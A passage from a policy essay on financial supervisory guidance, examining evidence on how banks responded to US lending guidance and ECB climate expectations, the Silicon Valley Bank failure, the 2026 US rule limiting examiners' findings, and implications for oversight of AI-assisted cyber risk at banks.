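The time firms need to make changes reduces all these figures. If a bank takes four months to carry out new advice, the letter produces five useful months in each 12-month period, and the 11-month rule produces none unless the bank starts work when the agency publishes its proposal. Replacing an old payment system may take two years, whether the request comes in a letter or a rule. Rules often give firms a long time to prepare, such as the roughly two years allowed for Australia's standard on operational risk. A letter usually takes formal effect at once, but that doesn't mean a bank can do the work any sooner.

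Advice often mixes lasting and short-lived parts. A bank will need to install security updates promptly for as long as it uses software, but "promptly" might have meant a month before Mythos and might mean a few days now. An authority could put the lasting duty in a rule and set the deadline in guidance, which it could revise whenever attackers get faster.

The European Central Bank took three months to send its letter about AI-assisted attacks, but it relied on DORA, the EU's law on technology risk in finance. The Commission proposed that law in September 2020, legislators adopted it in December 2022, and it did not apply until January 2025. The ECB could send the letter quickly because legislators had already worked out the duties behind it, and firms and authorities had had about two years to prepare. A supervisor without such a law could write just as quickly, but it would have to rely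 on firms' goodwill or whatever other power it had over them.

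## Did earlier guidance change what banks did?

A letter that reaches firms in three months achieves little if they don't change what they do. Parrillo's interviews could not measure how much banks changed. There is better evidence on lending, because American supervisors collect detailed records of it. Economists have used those records to test the effects of guidance from 2006 and 2013. The effects of the climate-risk expectations that the ECB published in 2020 are harder to test, but the ECB's disclosures about two banks show how long it took to move from advice to an order.

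### Leveraged loans in 2013 and 2014

A leveraged loan goes to a company that already owes a lot compared with what it earns. Large ones are usually syndicated, meaning that several lenders share the loan. This lending grew quickly after the 2008 financial crisis, and in March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued guidance in which they asked banks to be more careful with it. They warned, for example, that debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation would raise concerns in most industries. In November 2014 they published answers to frequently asked questions about the guidance.

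Calem, Correa and Lee (2017), in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, studied the effects of both documents using a registry of syndicated loans that US bank supervisors maintain. They measured the share of each lender's new syndicated term lending that went to "speculative-grade" companies, those with credit ratings below investment grade. They compared that share in the quarters after each document with the same lender's share at other times between late 2009 and autumn 2015, allowing for interest rates, market volatility and investors' appetite for risky bonds.

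The 2013 guidance had no visible effect. Banks' share of risky loans rose in the first quarter after it took effect and fell only after the agencies published their answers in 2014. Over the next four quarters, the share was about 27 percentage points below its average since the crisis. The average bank had been making 71% of these loans to speculative-grade companies, so a drop of that size would leave it at about 44%.

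This suggests that banks ignored the text until supervisors explained it, but the comparison has weaknesses. As a check, Calem and colleagues looked at nonbank lenders, such as investment funds, and found no similar fall. However, nonbanks in the registry lent almost exclusively to speculative-grade companies, so their share could hardly have moved unless they had changed their business. Oil prices also halved in the second half of 2014, which hurt many indebted energy companies, and the controls may not have fully accounted for this.

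It is also unclear whether the published answers caused banks to change their behavior. Calem and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the 2014 document could be seen as the culmination of active communication between banks and regulators. If so, banks may have responded to what examiners told them in private, and the answers merely came out around the same time. The difference would be important to a supervisor deciding whether to publish a clarification or send in examiners, but these data cannot show which one banks responded to.

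Banks cut back on loans to companies rated BB or B, the upper part of the speculative range. Calem and colleagues found no effect on loans rated CCC or below, which are the most likely to default.

### Which banks cut back, and who made the loans instead

Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, also found this delay. They concluded that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies had clarified it. That fits Parrillo's account, in which banks with examiners on site all year have the most to lose from arguing with them.

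Calem and colleagues, however, found that the large banks in the Federal Reserve's 2015 stress tests reacted much like banks outside the tests. Foreign banks seemed to cut back far more than American banks, but the gap mostly disappeared among the 125 most active lenders. The two studies may have grouped banks differently, since a bank can be large enough for a stress test without receiving the most intensive supervision. The evidence that banks cut back is stronger than the evidence about which banks cut back most.

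Kim and colleagues found that leveraged lending moved to nonbanks, which the bank supervisors' guidance did not cover, so some borrowers still got loans. The nonbanks did not lend on laxer terms than banks, but they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing leveraged lending.

Suppose a bank turns down a $100 million loan to a heavily indebted retailer. A credit fund makes the loan instead, using $40 million of its investors' money and $60 million it borrows from the same bank. The bank is safer than if it had lent to the retailer directly, because the fund's investors take the first $40 million of losses. But the bank could still lose up to $60 million, and its examiner sees a loan to a fund instead of a loan to a heavily indebted retailer.

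Calem and colleagues could not have seen much of this shift, because their registry leaves out loans that nonbanks arrange. Kim, Plosser and Santos warned in a blog post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?*, that policies aimed at risk in the whole banking system are more likely to provoke large responses with unintended consequences than policies aimed at individual banks.

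Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, later said that banks had "really kind of stayed on the rails" with leveraged lending. By then most of the heightened risk lay with nonbanks, and according to American Banker's *6 policy responses to leveraged lending fears* it was unclear which agency would be responsible for responding. A bank supervisor can succeed with the firms it oversees while the risk it worried about grows elsewhere. Regulators withdrew the guidance after a dispute over its legal status.

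### Commercial real estate and the thresholds of 2006

The earlier American example concerned loans for offices, shops, blocks of flats and construction projects. Smaller banks had been making many more of them since about 2003, and such loans had caused heavy losses in the 1980s. Regulators proposed guidance in January 2006 and made it final that December. The stated purpose of the OCC and Federal Reserve's *Concentrations in Commercial Real Estate Lending, Sound Risk Management Practices* (2006) was to reinforce sound risk management at banks with high and increasing concentrations of these loans.

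Unusually for guidance, it contained numbers. A bank could expect closer examination if it met either of two criteria:

- Its construction and land loans came to at least 100% of its capital, the cushion that absorbs losses.
- Its commercial real estate loans came to at least 300% of its capital and had grown by at least 50% in three years.

The growth condition was a concession to banks, which had complained during the consultation that many of them had held large amounts of these loans for years without serious losses. The agencies also insisted that the numbers were not limits and a bank with good controls could stay above them. Bankers feared that examiners would treat the numbers as limits anyway.

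*Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation* (Bassett and Marsh, 2014) compares banks above and below the thresholds, using quarterly reports from 1991 to 2011. The sample for total commercial real estate lending includes 2,837 banks. The paper measures how the gap in loan growth between banks above and below the 300% threshold changed after the guidance. It controls for each bank's finances, the economy in the states where the bank had branches, and national conditions.

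After the agencies finalised the guidance, the gap in quarterly lending growth widened by about 1.2 percentage points. Lending by banks above the line had already been growing more slowly once the controls were in place, so in total it grew about 8 percentage points a year more slowly than lending by banks below the line. For a bank with $100 million of capital and $310 million of these loans, the change after the guidance amounts to roughly $14 million less lending over a year.

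Banks far above the threshold, with loans worth more than 400% of their capital, slowed their lending while the proposal was still out for comment, and slowed it about twice as much once the guidance was final. Banks near the threshold did not react significantly until the guidance was final. Bassett and Marsh think these banks were lobbying for higher thresholds and hoped to avoid adjusting at all. Banks above the construction threshold slowed their construction lending sharply during the comment period. Afterwards, Bassett and Marsh could detect no separate effect of the guidance on construction lending, probably because the property crash made nearly every bank cut its construction loans.

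The main problem with the study is that the guidance became final a year before the recession began, and banks with a lot of property loans had good reasons to cut back that had nothing to do with their supervisors. To check for this, Bassett and Marsh ran the same analysis around the 2001 recession, as if regulators had issued the guidance two years before it. They found no significant slowdown in the hypothetical comment period. But banks above the line did slow down between 2000 and 2004, by about 0.8 percentage points a quarter, even though there was no such guidance then.

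Bassett and Marsh still believe that the guidance itself had an effect, and they are probably right, but the effect may have been much smaller than the headline figure of 1.2 points. If banks above the line would have slowed by 0.8 points in any recession, the guidance accounts for only about 0.4 points. The bank in the example would then have lent about $5 million less in a year because of the guidance, not $14 million. This calculation is crude because the two recessions were very different and both estimates are uncertain.

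Changes in other lending are a better sign that the guidance mattered. Banks above the real estate threshold also slowed their ordinary business lending after 2006, by about 0.7 percentage points a quarter, which they had not done around the 2001 recession. This slowdown remains when Bassett and Marsh control for each quarter separately. Their main results also show these banks' consumer lending growing faster, as if the banks were spreading their risks, but that result disappears under the same control. Regulators had not asked banks to lend less to businesses, and Bassett and Marsh consider the slowdown a possible unintended harm at a time when companies badly needed credit.

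### Did the property guidance make banks safer?

The thresholds did identify the banks most at risk. *An Analysis of the Impact of the Commercial Real Estate Concentration Guidance* (Friend, Glenos and Nichols, 2013) followed 7,379 banks from March 2007 to September 2011. Of the banks that met both criteria at the start, 23% failed, compared with 0.5% of those that met neither. Banks above the construction threshold caused an estimated 80% of the losses to the deposit insurance fund. Among banks with construction loans worth more than four times their capital, 46% failed.

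These figures support the regulators' judgment about where the risk lay. They give less support to the guidance as a remedy, because more than 1,900 banks were still above the construction threshold in March 2007 and 13% of them failed. A bank cannot quickly get rid of loans it has already made or promised, so guidance issued a year before a recession could do little about them. Regulators would have needed to act around 2003, when the boom at smaller banks was starting.

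The share of banks over at least one of the two concentration levels fell from 31% in 2006 to 11% at the end of 2011. Friend and colleagues did not formally test how much of that fall the guidance caused. Some banks left the group by failing or merging, and others raised capital. Bassett and Marsh leave the question of whether the banks that cut back became less risky overall for later research.

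Examiners did not apply the guidance quite as intended. As Bassett and Marsh recount, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that regulators had often treated the ratios as strict caps, and that some examiners had miscalculated them. Leaving out the growth condition would have been an easy mistake, and it would have changed the result for many banks. By the end of 2011, less than 2% of banks met the full real estate criterion, while many more were above the 300% line alone. But a fair number of banks that were over the levels in 2007 kept increasing their concentrations until 2011, so regulators cannot have enforced the ratios as strict caps everywhere.

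### The ECB's climate expectations

In November 2020, the ECB published a non-binding guide to climate-related and environmental risks. It wanted banks to understand and manage these risks, such as a flood that damages the houses securing a bank's mortgages or a carbon tax that ruins one of its borrowers. It was not aiming for a particular loan figure. When it reviewed banks' practices a year later, no bank came close to meeting all the ECB's expectations.

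ESG Today's *ECB Fines Spanish Bank ABANCA for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations* reports that the ECB's 2022 climate stress test found banks urgently needed to speed up their work on climate risk. That November, the ECB sent banks letters with timelines for managing climate risks adequately. Where banks missed their deadlines, it issued binding decisions under which they would owe a penalty for each day they were late.

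Two banks have paid such penalties. The ECB penalised ABANCA, a Spanish bank (ECB, 2025), and Crédit Agricole, one of the largest banks in Europe (ECB, 2026). Neither had completed a proper materiality assessment, in which a bank works out which climate and environmental risks are serious enough to affect its business. The deadlines and delays in the table come from ESG Post's *ECB fines ABANCA for failure to assess climate and environmental risks* and the law firm Peters & Peters.

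| Step | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| Deadline | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Delay | 65 days | 75 days |
| Penalty announced | 10 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
| Amount | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Amount per day of delay | About €2,900 | About €100,700 |

The daily amounts differ so much partly because the ECB considers a bank's daily turnover, how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Climate and environmental risks of financial institutions*, ABANCA could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. Firms have no such right of appeal against a paragraph in a guide.

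The ECB issued these binding decisions just over three years after its guide, and imposed the penalties about five years after it. By then, the problem had long since ended. If we count the days of delay from each deadline, ABANCA would have met the requirement in early June 2024 and Crédit Agricole in mid-August. Each bank therefore took about six months under a binding decision to do what it had not done properly in the previous three years. The threat of a daily penalty seems to have worked long before the ECB collected any money.

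These two banks are a very selective sample. The ECB penalised them for being late, so their cases don't show how other banks responded to the guide or the 2022 letters. Some may have done the work as soon as the ECB asked. The ECB addressed its expectations to all the large banks it supervises, so there is no comparison group to separate its influence from that of investors and governments, who were also asking about climate risk. The two banks had to produce an assessment, but producing one doesn't show that they changed their lending.

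More penalties may follow. In *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement*, the law firm Jones Day interprets the ABANCA case as a sign that the ECB is moving from asking banks to fix their remaining weaknesses to enforcing the requirements.

### Why banks responded when they did

The two American cases only partly support the idea that banks ignore vague guidance and obey precise guidance. The leveraged lending guidance of 2013 included a figure, six times earnings, and banks still took a year and a half to react. The property guidance also included figures, and the banks furthest above them reacted when it was only a proposal.

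One difference is that any bank could calculate its property ratio from its own reports, see that it was above the threshold, and expect an examiner to bring it up. Under the leveraged lending guidance, the agencies judged each loan. A bank that lent at seven times earnings could argue that the borrower was unusually sound, and it had little reason to turn down the fee until supervisors showed that they would not accept the argument. The ECB's guide left even more room for a bank to believe that it was doing enough.

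On this reading, banks respond once they know that they themselves fall short and that a supervisor will follow up. They can learn both from a clear threshold. Without one, they have to learn this later through a clarification, an examination or an order. Three cases are too few to prove this reading. Follow-up also does not always work; Silicon Valley Bank, for example, failed in 2023 with many supervisory findings still open.

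### What might carry over to AI

Most of financial supervisors' 2026 advice on AI resembles the ECB's climate guide more than the American lending guidance. Supervisors asked for inventories, assessments and plans, but few set a figure that firms could check themselves against. If firms respond as banks did to the climate guide, many will do part of the work and improve it only when their own supervisor says it is inadequate.

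In its July 2026 letter on AI-assisted attacks, the ECB set a deadline and asked each bank for a plan, which makes the letter more like the climate letters of November 2022. The ECB issued binding decisions to ABANCA and Crédit Agricole 13 and 15 months after those letters, and announced the penalties after three years or slightly more. At the same pace, banks with poor plans for AI-assisted attacks would receive binding decisions between August and October 2027, and penalties in the second half of 2029. The ECB could well move faster this time, because DORA already contains detailed duties on technology risk.

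Researchers will also find it harder to tell whether the AI letters worked. Loans are measured in euros or dollars, and banks report them on a standard form. Even so, Bassett and Marsh had to estimate part of their main measure for the years before 2008, because banks had not separately reported loans on buildings that the borrowers occupied. AI systems have no natural unit of measurement, so a bank could halve the length of its inventory by listing ten chatbots as one system, without changing its risks.

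A comparison group might be easier to find than a good measure. The ECB directly supervises euro-area banks with more than €30 billion in assets, along with some others, and those banks had to submit plans. Most banks just below that size answer to national supervisors and received only the milder statement from the European Supervisory Authorities. If both groups reported how quickly they installed urgent security updates before and after July 2026, researchers could check whether a gap opened between them, much as Bassett and Marsh did at the 300% line. Few banks are close to €30 billion, and the smaller ones may copy the larger, so a real effect could still be hard to detect.

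Thresholds would help with measurement and perhaps with compliance. But examiners had turned the rough indicators in the property guidance into caps, which is a reason American regulators might have wanted to limit thresholds in 2018. Banks could also game thresholds for AI. If a supervisor looked more closely at any bank that let software decide over 20% of its loans without human review, a bank could stay below the threshold by having an employee click "approve" on every decision.

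Whether activity would move to unsupervised firms depends on what the supervisor asks for. Advice to install updates faster gives a bank no activity to shift elsewhere, because it has to defend its own systems. Advice that makes a profitable use of AI slower or more expensive is closer to the leveraged lending case. Suppose supervisors persuade banks to test credit-scoring models for months before using them. An online lender with no bank supervisor could adopt the same models at once, win the customers and fund the loans by borrowing from the banks. The banks' own AI inventories would look better, and their supervisors might conclude that the guidance had worked.

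## What happens when supervisors cannot enforce what their guidance says?

Banks tend to act on guidance once they know a supervisor will follow up, but supervisors sometimes follow up too late. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 formal supervisory findings open when California's regulator closed it on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, had not completed an enforcement action over any of them. In 2025 and 2026, American bank regulators raised the standard examiners must meet to issue such findings. The regulators say this will focus examiners on the kind of danger that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank. Critics expect it to weaken oversight of AI-assisted attacks.

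### Sixteen months of warnings

Silicon Valley Bank's assets nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021. Its long-term securities lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It also relied heavily on uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. The FDIC estimated that the bank's failure would cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

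Twelve of the 31 open findings were "matters requiring immediate attention," the Federal Reserve's term for findings more urgent than ordinary matters requiring attention (MRAs). The dates below come from the Federal Reserve's review of the failure and from the GAO.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2020 | Urgent finding on how the bank fixed security vulnerabilities |
| 2 November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals |
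| Late 2021 | Supervisors consider a lower rating for governance and postpone it |
| 31 May 2022 | Urgent findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
| July 2022 | Supervisors begin an informal enforcement action |
| 17 August 2022 | Supervisors lower the bank's ratings |
| 15 November 2022 | Finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails, with the enforcement action still in draft |

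Sixteen months passed between the liquidity findings and the failure. The planned enforcement action was a memorandum of understanding, a mild step in which a bank commits to fixing specific problems. Even so, several groups of staff at the Federal Reserve and the Californian regulator had to agree on the text. They also delayed it while they considered whether upcoming examinations would turn up more to include.

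### Why supervisors did not act sooner

Many Federal Reserve staff blamed a change in culture. They told the Fed's reviewers that after 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no written policy required this. In 2021, staff told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. They postponed the lower governance rating partly because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier.

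The reviewers thought these changes had played a role but admitted that it was difficult to judge how large a role. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with staff, who had a reason to blame their superiors' policies. Resources had also tightened, as the banking industry's assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022 while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

The GAO put more weight on the Federal Reserve's procedures. Examiners had to consider ten factors when deciding whether to escalate a problem, including the number of open findings, but the procedures didn't specify how many findings were too many. Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many open findings as the average bank in its supervisory group. Federal Reserve officials defended the lack of fixed criteria because they wanted examiners to have discretion when new risks emerged.

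Another weakness was legal. A second GAO report (November 2024) noted that the Federal Reserve had no regulation or enforceable guidelines on corporate governance and risk management, and that this may have delayed stronger action. The urgent findings of May 2022 were about those subjects. Supervisors could tell the bank that its board was ineffective, but they had no specific, binding governance standard to enforce against it.

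A change of culture at the Federal Reserve can't be the whole explanation, because the FDIC was just as slow with Signature Bank, which failed two days later. The FDIC had made recommendations about Signature's liquidity in 2018 that were still open in 2023, and it issued an enforcement action only the day before the bank closed.

Supporters of the new limits argue instead that examiners had spread their attention too thinly. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting" and needed to concentrate on core financial risks. The list of open findings partly supports this. Thirteen of the 31 were about information technology and security, six were about liquidity, and only one was about interest-rate risk. According to the GAO, 15 of the 68 findings that examiners issued to the bank from 2018 onwards concerned liquidity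 or risk management.

Scattered attention could explain why examiners made their finding on interest-rate modelling so late, when rates had already been rising for months, but it does not explain well why the liquidity problem wasn't fixed in time. Examiners identified that problem in November 2021 and rightly called some of it urgent, but they did not force the bank to fix it soon enough. Making fewer minor findings might have helped them notice the interest-rate risk sooner. They needed a faster way to turn a finding into an order to deal with the liquidity problem.

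The argument was still going on in early 2026, when lawmakers asked Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, about plans for the consultancy Starling Trust Sciences to review the failure again (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

### What examiners may now criticise

Regulators wrote in SR 26-2, their April 2026 guidance on bank models, that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". On its own, this sentence added little to the 2021 rules, which still let examiners criticise a bank's underlying practice as deficient. On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalised a rule that made such criticism much harder.

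Since 2 November, either agency has been able to issue an MRA only for a violation of banking law or an imprudent practice linked to material financial harm. The Federal Register defines that harm as losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Damage to a bank's reputation counts only if it affects the bank's finances. Departing from the agencies' own safety and soundness guidelines does not count as a violation of law.

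The agencies refused to put a number on "material" or on "likely", the higher standard for an unsafe or unsound practice. Some commenters had suggested defining "likely" as a probability of at least 51%. The agencies replied that nobody can measure the probability of future harm so precisely, and that examiners should rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning". The threshold also varies with the bank's size and complexity. At a large, complex bank, serious damage to one business line may be enough, while at a small one examiners will generally look at the whole institution.

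Examiners can instead use supervisory observations for lesser weaknesses, but these have very little force. A bank's managers do not have to show them to the board. Examiners can't ask for a plan to fix the problem or track whether the bank is fixing it. If the bank ignores the same observation at several examinations, that alone does not justify an MRA.

Examiners may still use the facts behind an observation when they rate a bank, which gives banks some reason to take it seriously. That reason may weaken, because in May 2026 regulators proposed tying ratings more closely to banks' financial condition.

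The Federal Reserve adopted comparable standards without making a rule. In its first *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, dated 29 October 2025, it told staff to concentrate on material financial risks. It also proposed to restore supervisory observations, which it had abolished in 2013, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025). Fredrikson, another law firm, reports that an updated version replaced the statement on 30 April 2026. By June 2026, the Federal Reserve was directing examiners, in its *Supervisory Developments*, to use an observation for any shortcoming that did not meet the standard for a matter requiring attention (MRA).

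The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) warns staff not to assume that "current or past operating practices should continue". The new version also encourages banks to report Federal Reserve staff who do not follow the principles, according to Starling, the consultancy that Bowman planned to use. An examiner who is unsure whether a finding meets the standard may now worry that the bank will file a complaint as well as an appeal.

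Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve could make these changes immediately, without following the procedure for substantive regulations. The Federal Reserve has therefore used informal guidance to limit its examiners' informal power. Examiners are likely to follow the guidance because they work for the people who wrote it. But a future vice chair could reverse the principles just as quickly, whereas the OCC and the FDIC would have to go through rulemaking again to reverse theirs.

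### Would the new standard have caught Silicon Valley Bank?

The OCC and the FDIC argue in the Federal Register that throughout 2022 examiners could have considered a large rise in interest rates "reasonably foreseeable" and issued an MRA to a bank that was vulnerable to one. They also mention poor plans for emergency funding, on which Silicon Valley Bank had an open finding, as a practice that could put the insurance fund at risk.

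The agencies are probably right that examiners could still have issued the most important findings under the new rule. But Silicon Valley Bank already had findings about its liquidity, and its supervisor failed to escalate them. The new rule sets out when examiners may act but never requires them to. The GAO had recommended that the Federal Reserve adopt measurable criteria for escalation. It also asked Congress to consider triggers based on warning signs other than capital, because the bank's main capital ratio was 12% at the end of 2022, higher than the average for banks of its size.

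In August 2023 the FDIC moved towards such a trigger by telling examiners to consider enforcement when a serious problem remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. The 2026 rule contains nothing similar, so an examiner who wants an order over an uncorrected MRA must still show that harm is likely or has happened.

The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) had taken a position between these two, recommending guidance that would make supervisors of large banks assess both forward-looking risks and financial indicators.

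### Cyber security under the rule

A bank can have plenty of capital and still be easy to hack, so a standard based on financial harm could exclude many security problems. The agencies accept in the Federal Register that a serious risk of disruption to a bank's computer systems may in some cases be likely to cause material financial harm. Whether a particular vulnerability qualifies depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, and on whether other controls make up for the weakness.

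The agencies' example is unusually relevant to AI-assisted attacks. They say that attackers commonly exploit slow security updates and operating systems that the maker no longer supports, and that other controls may not readily make up for these weaknesses. The resulting harm can include interrupted services, stolen data and the expense of investigation and repairs. An examiner who finds slow updates can therefore cite the agencies' explanation of why they are dangerous.

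A serious cyberattack on any one bank is usually improbable in a given year but very expensive if it happens. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $400 million. The expected cost is $20 million a year, which might easily justify better defences, but few people would call the attack "likely". Some commenters raised this objection to the rule, but the agencies kept "likely" in it. The standard for an MRA is easier to meet, because the agencies explain that a reasonably foreseeable condition need not be the most probable one.

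### The argument over the limits

Banks and their supporters complain that examiners have used MRAs to manage details that have little to do with a bank's survival. One commenter told the agencies that a high percentage of findings concern non-financial risks and that bank employees spend more and more time on examiners' demands. The agencies largely agreed, and admitted that they had often kept MRAs open long after banks had fixed the problem, which cluttered the list that directors had to read.

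The OCC expects banks to save more than $100 million a year from having fewer MRAs, partly because they will need fewer consultants, who can charge up to $1,200 an hour. It acknowledges in the Federal Register that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of problems and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure. It considers this unlikely because it expects examiners to look harder for the biggest risks. That is plausible for bad loans or interest rates, which examiners know how to measure, but less convincing for cyber security, where a small weakness can lead to a large attack.

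Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, opposed the rule from the start. In a February 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren and other lawmakers objected that examiners would have to wait until harm was likely, and that the proposal set no clear expectations for deciding what was material. They also argued that because Congress had written explicit conditions about the probability and size of losses into some parts of the relevant statute, regulators should not read similar conditions into the parts where Congress had left them out.

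The statute's history partly supports the critics. The agencies rely on a definition that John Horne, a regulator of savings banks, gave Congress in 1966. Horne described an unsafe or unsound practice as imprudent conduct "the possible consequences of which" would be abnormal risk, loss or damage. The agencies kept the part about imprudence but replaced "possible" with "likely". They present the change as a policy about where to focus their effort, and regulators have some freedom to use less power than Congress gave them.

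After Anthropic announced Mythos, Warren connected the dispute to AI. In a June 2026 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Warren warned that such models could "supercharge" attackers and complained that the government had slashed the number of bank examiners (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren also wanted stronger rules on how banks find and fix vulnerabilities (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In October, Warren urged the banking regulators to scrap the new limits on bank examiners because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

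Bowman agrees that the threat is serious but would leave more of the response to banks. In September 2026 she said that boards and managers should work actively to prevent cyber incidents, and that supervisors should adjust their oversight to a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman: AI cyber threats need 'proactive risk management'*).

Supervisors' 13 findings on technology and security at Silicon Valley Bank show why this disagreement is hard to settle. The findings look like a distraction because the bank failed after a run on its deposits, but they would have looked like good supervision if criminals had shut down its payment systems instead. The effect of the new standards will also be hard to measure, because the Federal Reserve announced a 30% cut in its supervisory staff in the same month that it issued its first statement of principles, as senators complained in another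 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. If examiners miss something, either the new standards or the staff cut could be responsible.

### An examiner finds slow updates at a sound bank

Suppose a national bank has ample capital and earns $500 million a year. Its own policy is to install urgent security updates within 14 days. An OCC examiner finds that the bank takes 45 days on average. No attacker has broken in, and the bank has lost nothing.

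Before 2 November, the examiner could have called this a deficient practice and issued an MRA without estimating any financial loss. The bank would have had to correct it, and the examiner could have checked on its progress. The Federal Reserve did something similar in June 2020, when it issued Silicon Valley Bank the urgent finding on vulnerabilities while rating the bank satisfactory. That finding was still open when the bank failed 33 months later, so the old standard didn't guarantee that banks would correct the problems examiners found.

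Now the examiner must first show that 45 days is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. Pointing to faster banks is not enough, because the agencies say prudence does not require best practice. The bank's failure to follow its own policy is better evidence, and so are the warnings about AI-assisted attacks that cyber security agencies published in 2026, because they made fast attacks foreseeable.

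The examiner must then connect the delay to the bank's finances. If the slow updates affect only staff laptops, and an attack through them would cost about $5 million, the loss would be 1% of a year's profit. If they affect servers that handle payments, an attack could stop payments for a week, cost $150 million and drive depositors away. The table gives the probable results, based on the rule's text because the rule has been in force for only about a month and findings are confidential.

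| Where updates are slow | Before 2 November | Since 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Staff laptops, well separated from payment systems | MRA possible | Probably an observation |
| Servers that handle payments | MRA | Probably an MRA |
| The same servers, while criminals are using the flaw against other banks | MRA, perhaps a binding order | MRA, perhaps a binding order |

The rule makes the most difference to the laptops. Attackers can use AI to combine small weaknesses, as ASIC warned in May, so the laptops may matter more than they seem to. The rule allows an examiner to consider several practices together, but the examiner would have to work out how an attacker could get from a laptop to the payment system, which takes time and technical skill.

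If the examiner settles for an observation, the bank can decide to do nothing. A year later the updates may still take 45 days, but the examiner can't issue an MRA unless something has changed at the bank or in its operating environment. A new AI model that turns a published flaw into a working attack within hours could count as such a change, so the bank might receive an MRA for a practice that drew only an observation the year before. The European Central Bank, by contrast, asked its banks for action plans without first having to show that any one of them faced material harm.

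Slow updates are also a fairly easy case, because banks have installed security updates for decades and broadly agree that they should do it quickly. They don't yet agree on how much freedom to give an AI agent that can move money. Commenters asked the agencies to explain what prudent operation means for emerging risks and novel activities, but the agencies declined to write a list. Two days after the rule took effect, the OCC published its framework for reviewing banks' AI, which doesn't create expectations for banks either.

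An examiner who thinks a bank has given an AI agent too much access to its payment system therefore has to argue that the bank is breaking a standard the industry has not settled. The agencies kept the right to call even a widespread practice imprudent. But an examiner would need objective facts to support that judgment, and there may be few until a bank loses money through its agents.

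## Is it legitimate to govern by guidance?

In 2026, American regulators narrowed what examiners could demand, partly because they thought examiners spent too much time on minor problems. Banks' lawyers make a more basic complaint, that supervisors use guidance to make law without following the procedures legislatures set for lawmaking. That complaint would stand even if examiners always picked the right problems.

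### When does guidance become law?

When a legislature lets an authority make binding rules, it usually requires the authority to stay within its powers, consult the people affected and give reasons. If firms have no practical choice but to follow a guidance letter, the authority can get the same obedience without meeting those requirements. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that law made by agencies is legitimate only where the agency "scrupulously observes" the procedures Congress specified.

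Banks' obedience to guidance doesn't prove that the supervisor has made new law, because banks also obey letters that remind them of existing law. The objection holds only if the guidance requires something the underlying duty did not. Suppose a statute tells banks to manage technology risk prudently. A supervisor who writes that prudent banks install urgent security updates quickly has explained the statute, but one who gives every bank 72 hours and treats a bank that takes 80 as a lawbreaker has added a rule.

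Some American courts use a test of this kind. In a 2002 case that General Electric brought against the EPA, a federal appeals court held that guidance is binding in practice if it appears binding on its face or if the agency applies it as binding. Another appeals court asked in 2015 whether the agency's staff were genuinely free to use their own judgment. If guidance fails the test, the agency should have put it through notice and comment. Few of these cases have involved bank supervisors, so nobody can be sure how courts would rule on their guidance.

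### Did Congress agree to this?

The fullest defence of supervisors comes from Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017 and so helped to run the system he defends. In 2019 a lawyer for large banks told a Senate committee that the word "supervision" appeared nowhere in the legal framework for banking. In *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law*, Tarullo (2022) replies that related words appear in federal statutes dozens of times. One section of the Federal Reserve Act uses "examine", "supervise" and "regulate" to mean different things. Congress also requires an inspector general to review an agency's supervision whenever a bank failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, which would be odd if Congress had never expected the agency to supervise.

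Congress also understood how supervisors get banks to comply. The Supreme Court said in 1963 that banks tended to follow agencies' recommendations without formal proceedings, and it praised how well the system worked. Congress has since given the agencies more powers to penalise banks and made more matters subject to their approval.

Tarullo's other argument is practical. In his AI example, the agencies issue guidance that lets banks replace loan officers with AI for small loans, but says they should compare the model's predictions with actual repayments at least monthly. Examiners then issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) almost automatically to any bank that does not. He calls the example unrealistic and concedes that a court would be more likely to treat such guidance as a rule. But he doubts that the agencies could write a good rule, because the models change quickly and banks use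 them differently. A rule would be either so vague that examiners kept all their discretion, or so blunt that it banned some models or made banks hold much more capital.

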